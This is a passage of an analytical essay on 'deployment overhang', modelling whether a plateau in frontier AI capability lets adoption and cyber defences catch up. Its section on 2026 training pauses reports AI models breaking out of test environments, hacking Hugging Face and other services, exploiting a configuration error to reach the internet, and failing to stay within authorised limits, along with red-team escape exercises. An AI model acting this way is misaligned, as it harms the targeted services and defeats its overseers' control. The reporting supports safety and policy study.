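# Deployment overhang: whether a plateau in AI capability gives adoption and defences time to catch up

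## What deployment overhang is and why a plateau might matter

Deployment overhang is the gap between what the most capable AI models can do and what people have put to productive use or built defences against. One example is the use of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. (An agent is a model with tools, so it can run code or send messages as well as write text.) Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, and only one run in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

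The five-hour and 42-minute figures are not directly comparable, as Anthropic itself warned. METR's figure is a time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It measures the difficulty of the task, and a model may finish a five-hour task in far less time. METR also tests models without human interruptions or real consequences. Anthropic relied more on the trend. Between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest runs nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic inferred that its models could already handle more independence than users gave them, and it called the difference "deployment overhang". The inference is plausible but loosely supported, because Anthropic was also improving the product daily and its user base was changing.

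### The adoption gap and the defence gap

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The adoption gap is the set of tasks that frontier models could do but that people and firms do not give them. The gap exists partly because people do not know what the models can do. In *The Overhang*, the business-school professor Mollick (2026) described asking GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, for a trailer for his forthcoming book. The model built an animated scene in Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, wrote a script, generated voices and music, and delivered the film 45 minutes later. Mollick had not known that it could use Blender.

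The gap also persists among people who know what the technology can do. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and doctor training before wide use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Large firms have a similar gap. In a McKinsey survey covered in The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks*, 89 percent of organisations used AI somewhere in 2026, but only 46 percent had moved past the pilot stage.

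The defence gap is the set of harms that frontier models could help cause and that nothing yet prevents. The clearest cases are in software. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that becomes known or comes under attack before a fix exists. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects users only once they have installed it. So a model that finds vulnerabilities faster than people can write and install patches widens the defence gap, even if nobody has misused the model yet.

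Anthropic faced this situation in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on AI governance, the company judged the model's cybersecurity skills too advanced for a broad release. It instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could get ahead before less responsible actors had similar capabilities. This approach, called managed access, gives a capable model to chosen users, such as defenders of important software, before or instead of the public. It helps only while nobody else can get a comparable model. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available the adaptation buffer. Open-weight models can end this buffer because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware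 can run and alter them.

Closing the gap in adoption can widen the gap in defences. A firm that connects a model to its customer records makes better use of existing AI capability, but also gives intruders one more thing to attack.

### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI has popularised a related term, "capability overhang". In January, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and "how typical users are using ...", which covers adoption but not defences. The definition varied even within that month. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries capture from it. This is a harder standard, since a firm may use a model heavily and gain little. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, defines the overhang as the gap between those who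 take advantage of the tools and everyone else, which leaves out what the models can do.

OpenAI's measurement fits Osborne's version best. The company counted reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while it works through a problem, and found that a user at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many as the median user on the same paid plan. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the ceiling of what the tools can do. The company also thinks the ratio understates the overhang, and it may be right. But the ratio cannot show whether the overhang is growing, because it can shrink while both groups of users fall further behind the frontier.

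OpenAI also gains from wider use. Osborne heads OpenAI for Countries, the programme through which the company helps governments adopt its products, and OpenAI presents that programme as a remedy for the overhang. The German technology site heise online objected in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that heavier use would benefit OpenAI first of all, and that AI may not be ready for deployment everywhere. It also questioned OpenAI's use of the statistic that 19 percent of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried data analysis, since those people may have no data to analyse. This objection applies to any count of unused features, because an unused feature belongs to the overhang only if somebody has a use for it, and the count doesn't show whether anybody does. The idea of an overhang does not depend on OpenAI, however. Mollick defines capability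 overhang in much the same way, as the distance between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them.

You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang* uses "hardware overhang" to mean existing computing power that AI developers lack the algorithms to use fully. Hardware overhang concerns how far models could still improve on existing machines, whereas deployment overhang concerns what people do about the models they already have.

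### Plateaus and catch-up jumps

A plateau is a period in which the capability of the best models grows little or not at all, whatever the cause. Recognising one requires comparing models across years, and single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are bad for this because models soon score close to full marks. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between those two models correspond to about four doublings, or tasks sixteen times as long.

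In a plateau, the best ECI score would stay flat, or nearly so. However, developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which could raise the score without improving general ability. A model that specialises in one field may also get a low overall score and still be formidable in that field, so the best ECI score could stay flat while models get better at breaking into computers. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index, which draws on tests that the general index leaves out.

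A plateau could occur if known training methods stopped producing better models. Cost could also cause one, because at some point the next model may cost more than investors will pay. The Tribune reported that McKinsey listed chips, and then electricity and grid connections, as constraints on expansion. Companies and governments could also decide to stop developing more capable models.

There have been recent moves to slow AI development deliberately, though none amounts to a plateau. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry slow its gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. He was explicit that pacing did not mean halting. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again asked for a slower pace but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".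 The second essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay applies to only one company, and a competitor that keeps training can still advance the frontier, which is set by the best model from any developer.

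Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up part of the lost time, though by no means all. Over a longer stop, developers could accumulate larger gains by improving their methods while holding back the big training runs, and then release those gains together. This could produce a catch-up jump, a sudden rise in capability after a plateau to the level that the earlier trend would have reached. McKinsey estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can reliably perform has doubled about every four months since 2023. If task length grew at that rate, a full catch-up after a one-year plateau would mean three doublings at once, for example from two-hour tasks to sixteen-hour tasks. Such a jump is not guaranteed. If a technical limit caused the plateau, progress might resume slowly, or from a lower base than the old trend would suggest.

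### The claim in four premises

Businesses and people who worry about AI safety both have reasons to welcome a slowdown. The National argued in *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) that companies need time to redesign their work around the models they already have, much as factories once had to be redesigned around electric motors, and that a backlog of valuable uses would remain even if frontier development paused tomorrow. On safety, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

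Neither argument requires a complete halt. Applied to a plateau, and with the steps written out, the combined claim is this:

1. The capability of frontier models stops rising.
2. Adaptation continues. Firms go on adopting, defenders go on patching, and institutions, researchers and workers go on adjusting.
3. The deployment overhang therefore shrinks.
4. A smaller overhang makes the next jump in capability less harmful.

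People learn by practice, so they might keep adapting to AI during a plateau, but data on Claude Code use leaves this uncertain. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and new models kept coming out while Anthropic collected the data. Whether adaptation continues also depends on the cause of the plateau. During its chosen delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, as UA.News reported, and has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. A company that stopped because it ran out of money might well cut its safety and security teams.

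For a plateau to let adoption and defences catch up, work on both must continue and nothing else can widen the gap in the meantime. The second condition is fairly safe to assume for adoption but much less so for defence, because attackers adapt too. They can discover abilities in an existing model, just as Mollick did, and open-weight releases can give more people access to those abilities even when the frontier isn't advancing.

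Whether a smaller overhang softens the next jump in capability depends on how well today's preparations work against future models. An installed patch removes its flaw however capable attackers become, but a safeguard designed around the behaviour of current models may fail on stronger ones. Similarly, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes current models are close enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying, and much of his case depends on that. Wider adoption leaves fewer changes to absorb at once when better models arrive, but it also makes more of the economy dependent on them.

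Evidence on the second premise can only be indirect, because frontier capability kept rising through 2024–2026 and nobody has observed a real plateau from start to finish. Adoption by firms and workers is evidence about whether adaptation continues when models stop changing, and how quickly the adoption gap would then close. Patching provides similar evidence about defence. Whether it narrows the gap or only stops it from widening depends on how many flaws remain undiscovered and how long a head start defenders have. Public institutions and physical defences may adapt steadily and still need longer than any plausible plateau lasts. Alignment research matters as much to the final premise as to whether adaptation continues, because its results have to hold for models that do not exist yet. The labour market also matters to both, because workers who move into new jobs during a plateau are better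 placed only if the next models do not eliminate those jobs.

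## How the gap grows, shrinks and jumps: a simple model

A plateau shrinks the deployment overhang, and a catch-up jump enlarges it again. A small model can show which effect is larger. Nelson and Phelps developed the original version in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966) to explain the economic value of education. Better-educated American farmers had adopted new methods sooner, so they distinguished the technology available in theory from the technology in use, and assumed that a fixed share of the gap closes each year, with a larger share where people are better educated. The same assumption can describe how firms and defenders catch up with frontier models.

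### The steady gap

Let F be the level of the best model, measured in ECI points and rising by g points a year. Let D be the absorbed level, meaning the level of capability that people have already put to use or built defences against. The overhang is F − D. If people absorb it at a constant proportional rate k, then

dD/dt = k(F − D)

where dD/dt is the speed at which the absorbed level rises. With k = 0.5 and a gap of 30 points, for instance, D rises at 15 points a year.

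Progress at the frontier adds g points a year to the gap, and adaptation removes k(F − D). The gap stops changing when these are equal, which happens at

F − D = g/k

The gap drifts towards g/k from wherever it starts, because people adapt faster than the frontier moves when the gap is wider than g/k, and more slowly when it is narrower. Once the gap reaches g/k, the absorbed level trails the frontier by 1/k years.

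In a plateau, g drops to zero. People go on adapting, but they slow down as less remains to absorb. Starting from the steady gap, after T years the overhang is

(g/k)e^(−kT)

where e is about 2.718. It keeps shrinking without ever quite reaching zero. Nelson and Phelps drew the same conclusion about an economy whose technology stagnates.

### A two-year plateau

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the arithmetic is not from a published source. The example uses g = 15, which is close to the measured pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that frontier progress rose from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15 after April 2024, and a later Epoch AI estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. The example also uses k = 0.5, which is a guess.

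The steady gap is then 15/0.5 = 30 points. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162, and the September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores about 133. A 30-point gap in June 2026 would therefore mean that people were using, and were protected against, AI roughly as capable as that version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

If the frontier stands still for two years, the gap falls from 30 points to about 11. A full catch-up jump then adds the 30 points of progress that the plateau held back, which widens the gap to about 41.

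A gap of 41 is better than the 60 that the same jump would have produced with no time to adapt, but worse than the 30 that would have held if progress had never stopped. Someone already living through a plateau, and expecting a jump at the end of it, should compare 41 with 60 and use the time to adapt. Someone deciding whether to want a plateau at all should compare 41 with 30, because without the plateau there would have been no jump.

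The extra 11 points come from slower adaptation during the plateau. People absorb only 19 points in those two years, rather than the 30 they would have absorbed under steady progress, because the gap that drives adaptation keeps shrinking. The frontier ends up in the same place either way, so the shortfall adds to the gap.

This holds for a plateau of any length. After a full catch-up the gap is (g/k)e^(−kT) + gT. Dividing by the steady gap g/k gives

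e^(−kT) + kT

which equals 1 when T is zero. Its slope is k(1 − e^(−kT)), which is positive for every T above zero, so the whole expression is always greater than 1. At a constant k, then, a plateau followed by full catch-up always ends with a larger gap than steady progress would have left. Nor does it matter whether the gap had settled at g/k beforehand. With these values of g and k, a two-year plateau costs the same 11 points from any starting gap.

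If progress resumes at its old pace after the jump, the gap is back down to 34 points two years later. Added up over time, the plateau reduces the gap by about 22 point-years (one point-year is a gap of one point lasting one year), and the aftermath adds the same amount back. If harm is proportional to the gap, the plateau postpones harm without changing the total. If harm rises more steeply than the gap, so that one year at 40 points is worse than two at 20, the plateau increases total harm.

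### Two escapes

A plateau can still leave a smaller gap than steady progress would, if the jump that follows is smaller than the ground people gained during the plateau. In the two-year example they gained 19 points, so the gap stays under 30 if the jump is less than 19 points, or 63 percent of the missed progress. After a five-year plateau, the jump would have to be less than about 27 of the 75 points missed, or 37 percent. However long the plateau lasts, people can never gain more than the 30 points they were behind at the start.

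There are few known precedents for a full catch-up, at least when something outside the technology caused the pause. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts drew on several hundred graphs of technological progress to find out whether a temporary ban on AI progress would end in a burst of growth. It found no good example of such a catch-up. The nearest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Two years of very fast gains followed, but they did not bring the record back to its old trend.

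AI Impacts suggested several reasons why catch-up is uncommon. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people leave a field that has stopped, and makers of its key inputs lose a customer. The last reason applies fairly strongly to AI, because the industry buys a large share of the most advanced chips.

However, optical cables did return fully to trend after a pause. Progress had stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, and performance jumped once engineers had all three. AI Impacts rightly did not treat the case as a precedent for a ban, but it is a precedent for a plateau that begins because known training methods have stopped working. After that kind of plateau, it seems less safe to assume that the jump will fall short of a full return to trend.

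A plateau can also leave a smaller gap if adaptation speeds up while capability is flat. Firms might finish projects that they would otherwise have restarted for each new model, and defenders might work through old flaws without new ones arriving. Suppose k rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during a one-year plateau. The gap falls from 30 points to 6.7, and a full catch-up of 15 points in capability then raises it to 21.7. If k had stayed at 0.5, the gap would have ended at 33.2.

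For a one-year plateau, k has to rise only to about 0.7 for a full catch-up to leave the gap where it was. But the required k rises quickly as the plateau gets longer, as the table shows for g = 15 and a normal k of 0.5.

| Length of plateau | Gap at its end | Gap after full catch-up | Largest jump that keeps the gap at or below 30 | k needed during the plateau to offset a full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
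| 6 months | 23.4 | 30.9 | 6.6 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 18.2 | 33.2 | 11.8 | 0.69 |
| 2 years | 11.0 | 41.0 | 19.0 | no value is enough |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 77.5 | 27.5 | no value is enough |

After two years, the missed progress amounts to 30 points. If capability then jumped by that full amount, people would be as far behind as when the plateau began, even if they had absorbed everything the existing models could do. Faster adaptation can offset a full jump only when the plateau is shorter than 1/k years, with k at its normal value. After a longer plateau, people can avoid falling further behind than before only if the jump is smaller or if they have made preparations that work against models that do not exist yet. The equation leaves out such preparations because D cannot rise above F.

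### How fast people adapted to earlier technologies

All of this depends on k, which nobody has measured for AI. The history of other technologies suggests that 0.5 is fast. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that a technology arrived in a country 45 years after its invention on average. They inferred the arrival date from the shape of the country's usage curve, which climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently.

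The absorbed level trails a steadily moving frontier by 1/k years, so k is roughly one divided by the lag. A lag of 45 years gives a k of about 0.02 and, if the frontier rises 15 points a year, a steady gap of 675 points. That is absurdly large, given that only 36 points separate the first GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5. If k really were that low, the AI overhang would be far below its steady size and would keep widening for decades.

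The average is a poor guide, though, because steamships and railways weigh heavily in it. An earlier draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), gave lags of 118 years for steam and motor ships, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet. Lags were on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and this trend began long before computers. The United States got most of the technologies early, electricity by 37 years and the internet by three. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent mobile networks. The next table converts some of its average lags into values of k and shows how much of the gap a two-year plateau would close at each value.

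| Technology | Average adoption lag | Implied k | Share of the gap closed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4G mobile networks | 2 years | 0.50 | 63% |
| Internet | 6 years | 0.17 | 28% |
| Personal computers | 14 years | 0.07 | 13% |
| Electricity | 49 years | 0.02 | 4% |

The worked example assumes that society adapts to AI as fast as countries adopted 4G, the quickest technology in the set. That assumption is generous, because the 4G data count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, and operators were upgrading an existing system. Swapping a better model into an existing chatbot may resemble the move to 4G, but reorganising a hospital around AI is probably closer to electrification.

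Another problem is that these lags measure when a technology arrives, and AI has already arrived almost everywhere that has the internet, so the adoption gap is mostly about depth of use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the two by treating a late arrival as a sideways shift in a country's usage curve and shallow use as a downward shift. A single k would combine these two processes, even though they can move in opposite directions. Fink and colleagues found that arrival lags had fallen faster in developing economies than in advanced ones, while for technologies invented before 1990 the difference in depth of use had grown. Mobile networks were an exception.

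*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) comes closer to a direct measurement, because its data on about 115 technologies include how intensively people used them. On average, countries closed 3.7 percent of the remaining distance to their long-run level of use each year, a rate at which closing half of it takes 19 years. For technologies invented since 1950, the rate was about 6 percent. With k at 0.06, a two-year plateau would close only 11 percent of the gap. However, these rates come from comparing countries, and many of the obstacles in a poor country do not exist for a bank in London, so k is probably higher for firms in rich countries. Coding assistants took one to four years to spread among software developers, which would imply a k between 0.25 and 1.

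At the slow end of this range, a plateau matters much less. With k = 0.06 and a starting gap of 30 points, two more years of steady progress would widen the gap to 55 points. A two-year plateau followed by a jump to the same capability level would widen it to 57. People adapt so slowly that the gap ends up almost the same size whether the frontier moves smoothly or in a jump.

### Where the model could mislead

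F can be measured in ECI points, which describe models, but D cannot, because nobody can score a hospital's use of AI, or a power grid's defences against it, on the same scale. Even for F, a single scale is a simplification. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures, including one for mathematics alone, and takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons so that progress forms roughly a straight line.

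The size of the gap can depend heavily on the choice of scale. If task length doubles every five ECI points, a gap of 30 points means that people use AI for tasks one sixty-fourth as long as the frontier allows. But if the proportional rule is applied directly to task length, much as Nelson and Phelps applied it to a level of technology that grew exponentially, the same k and pace of progress mean that people settle at tasks about one-fifth as long as the frontier allows. The figure of 30 therefore shouldn't be given much weight. The ranking of outcomes depends less on the scale. On the task-length scale, too, a two-year plateau with full catch-up leaves people further behind than steady progress would, using AI for tasks about one-ninetieth as long as the frontier allows.

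The ranking needs only the weak assumption that a higher frontier makes people adapt faster, or at least gives them more to adapt to. Halting the frontier then slows adaptation, so if the frontier later catches up fully with its original path, the gap is larger than it would be without the plateau. The gap would be smaller only if a moving frontier hinders adaptation more than it encourages it. That isn't unreasonable, since a firm may put off a project because it expects a better model in three months.

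Nelson and Phelps also considered a fixed delay, in which every new technique takes the same time to reach practice. Under steady progress, a fixed delay of two years produces the same constant gap of 30 points as k = 0.5, so the two would be hard to distinguish using data from 2024–2026. They differ in a plateau, when a fixed delay would let people absorb the full 30 points in two years. If the frontier then caught up fully with its earlier trend, the gap would return to 30, apparently no worse than before the plateau. But the new capabilities would take two years to reach practice while the frontier kept climbing, so the gap would reach 60 before it fell. Nelson and Phelps found the fixed delay unsatisfactory, since people presumably hurry more when unadopted techniques are more profitable.

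Adoption may also follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, as hybrid corn did in the American Midwest. One explanation is that people learn from earlier users, who are few at the start. If AI is still on the lower part of such a curve, adoption could speed up during a plateau just because there were more users to learn from. The plateau would hardly slow adoption, since the pace would depend little on how capable the best AI was. However, Comin and colleagues found that S-curves usually fit badly when the measure of adoption includes how much each adopter uses the technology.

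Constant k is the model's least realistic assumption. Even if k never changed over time, it would differ between tasks. If two gaps both start at 30 points, and people close one at k = 2 and the other at k = 0.1, a two-year plateau leaves less than one point of the first and almost 25 points of the second. If the slower process is the protection of hospitals or water systems, their risk depends on the second gap, and an average of the two would be falsely reassuring.

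Finally, the equation leaves out the many thresholds in real adaptation. A regulator may refuse to approve a medical system until its error rate falls below some limit. If capability plateaus just short of that limit, the system won't be adopted however long the plateau lasts. Harm can have thresholds too. If serious damage begins only when attackers are 50 points ahead of defences, neither a 30-point lead nor a 41-point lead is dangerous, so the plateau's extra 11 points don't matter. If it begins at 35, the extra 11 points are enough to cause serious damage.

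## What the record of 2024–2026 can tell us without a real plateau

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 137 in September 2024 to about 169 in September 2026, so those two years contain no plateau. They do contain some flat stretches of a few months, two episodes that many people took for the start of a plateau, and several deliberate stops.

### The frontier kept moving

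Epoch AI dates the current pace to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the frontier has advanced in almost a straight line at 14 points a year, whereas non-reasoning models had gained only 6 a year. The table compares some record scores with the trend line for reasoning models.

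| Release | Model | ECI score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
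| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 165.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 |

Epoch AI fitted the line to records up to June 2026, so the last two trend values are extrapolations. The last two scores also come from a revised scoring method, although the revision moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Claude Fable 5.2 as above the trend but cautioned that it was only one data point. The model's score of 174 is at the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend predicted for a new record at that date. The commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched this score. The second result makes a fluke less likely. If the pace changed in the autumn of 2026, it increased.

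Progress was less even from month to month, and flat stretches of about three months are normal. The record did not move between September and December 2024, between December and the end of March 2025, or between June and September 2026. It rose by only 0.3 points between August and mid-November 2025. The trend line climbs 3.5 points in three months, so a three-month lull is easy to mistake for a plateau. It is also too short for much adaptation, because people would close only about 12 percent of the gap at the rate of k = 0.5 used in the worked example.

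### Two false alarms

In November 2024, during one of these lulls, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion internally, had improved less than the company expected. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His claim was about one method, training ever larger models on ever more data.

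OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning, so larger pretraining runs were still producing better models. But it was five points below o1, released ten weeks earlier. The reports were broadly right that pretraining alone had become a slow route to better models, but they were a poor guide to the frontier as a whole because reasoning models already offered a faster one. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40 percent in October 2024, according to Epoch AI. A firm that read the reports in November and planned for a stable frontier would have had about five weeks before o1 raised the record by six points.

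GPT-5 caused the second alarm, in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and when they found a modest improvement, some concluded that AI progress was levelling off. But GPT-5 was within a tenth of a point of the trend on the ECI. It seemed disappointing partly because OpenAI had been releasing models so often. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points higher than the two-month-old o3-pro, but 24 points higher than the first GPT-4.

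The months after the launch looked more like a plateau than the launch did. By mid-November 2025 the best score was almost four points below the trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then made up most of the difference, and GPT-5.2 Pro brought the best score back to the trend by 11 December. This catch-up was complete but very small. It is weak evidence of what would follow a long plateau, because developers had kept training new models throughout and hadn't released a much better one.

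### The deliberate stops of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In RL, which is central to how developers build reasoning models, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score.

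The pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead while the largest planned RL run stayed on hold. OpenAI spent the time isolating its research systems from the internet and extending its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but kept holding back some small experimental runs.

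OpenAI had a separate reason to slow GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August the company announced that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI released Astra in early September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The delay may have lengthened that summer's lull in the ECI record.

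OpenAI paused work again in September, this time suspending RL training and internal use of its frontier models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. As in August, the pause did not apply to the products customers were using.

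During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The exercise also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying error since February, but its developers issued a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Until then, users of the released versions were exposed.

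In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public may have waited only about a month longer for a better OpenAI model.

After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a similar pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of that month, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some training for several weeks, in its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks).

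All these stops were too short to make much difference to the frontier. Two weeks of progress adds about half a point to the ECI, and 11 days about 0.4. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for one leading model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159 to 166, so nobody could have detected a two-week stop in the index even if every developer had taken part. Adoption and defences would not have caught up noticeably either, since at k = 0.5 people close about 2 percent of the gap in two weeks.

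### The case for an extra year or two

The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his September essay would be a much longer delay. Gaining it by pacing alone would require a steep slowdown if critical levels of capability are close, and nobody knows how close they are. If the critical level is 14 ECI points above today's frontier, or one year away at the current pace, gaining one extra year would mean halving the pace, and gaining two would mean cutting it to a third. If the level is 42 points away, gaining one extra year would mean cutting the pace by only a quarter.

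The industry had endorsed the general idea before Amodei's essay appeared. Axios reported that by 19 August all the frontier AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios called "pacing" an "anodyne" term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Signing such a letter commits the companies to little unless they also agree on how fast is too fast and let someone check.

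Amodei had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to a version of this. OpenAI also proposed measuring the pace of progress by the perplexity of its base models. A base model is one that has only been pretrained, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could show progress before a model is released, which the ECI can't do. But it would miss most of what RL adds, so a regulator who had watched only perplexity in late 2024 could have overlooked the arrival of reasoning models.

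Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that the leading companies could gain a full year on their own. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 157.3 on the ECI, a level the frontier had first passed in March. If only the leaders slowed down, a developer four or five months behind could reach the critical level long before the extra year ended, unless its progress depended on copying theirs. The leaders would also have given up some of their advantage. Zvi argued that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody anticipated, and that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. Competition is a weaker objection to a slowdown that includes Chinese developers. Amodei did ask for international cooperation, but such an agreement would be much harder to reach.

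Zvi also thinks the companies' plans are inadequate for what they are trying to build. He wrote that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence if nobody has a good plan even for one that behaves as intended. On this view, an extra year helps little unless someone uses it to produce such a plan.

### Substitutes for a plateau

The best available substitute is a study that follows the same people for a year or more while they use one unchanged model or tool. It can test directly whether people keep finding new uses and firms keep reorganising their work when the technology doesn't change. It could also give a value of k for a particular workplace. Open-weight models make such studies practical, because a downloaded copy changes only when its owner alters or replaces it. The data on experienced Claude Code users could not separate learning from self-selection.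 To do that, researchers would need to include people who give up on the tool as well as those who stay.

Even a good study of this kind would differ from a real plateau, because participants would know that better models existed elsewhere. A firm might postpone an expensive project until it could upgrade, or rush one because its competitors had already upgraded. We would also learn little about defence, since attackers would not be restricted to the same model.

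Restricted releases are better for studying defence. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited Astra's cyber abilities, selected defenders could use a capability that most attackers lacked. Researchers can count how many flaws those defenders fix, and how many users install the fixes, before a comparable model becomes widely available. The systems and attackers are real, which is a major advantage over a laboratory test. But AI capability keeps improving during a restricted release, so defenders face new capabilities while still fixing the flaws the last model found. The results may therefore understate what defenders could do in a plateau. They also don't measure ordinary adoption, because ordinary users don't have the model.

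Training pauses are the least informative of the three. They can show whether a developer will stop when its own rules require it, what its staff do with the time, and whether it waits for the promised safeguards before restarting. OpenAI's 2026 record on these narrow questions is fairly encouraging, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The pauses cannot test whether hospitals or banks would catch up, since nothing changed for them. They also cannot test the catch-up jump, because a few weeks of missed progress is too little to measure. Even six weeks of progress, the minimum length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, amounts to less than two ECI points.

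## How far firms and workers have adopted AI

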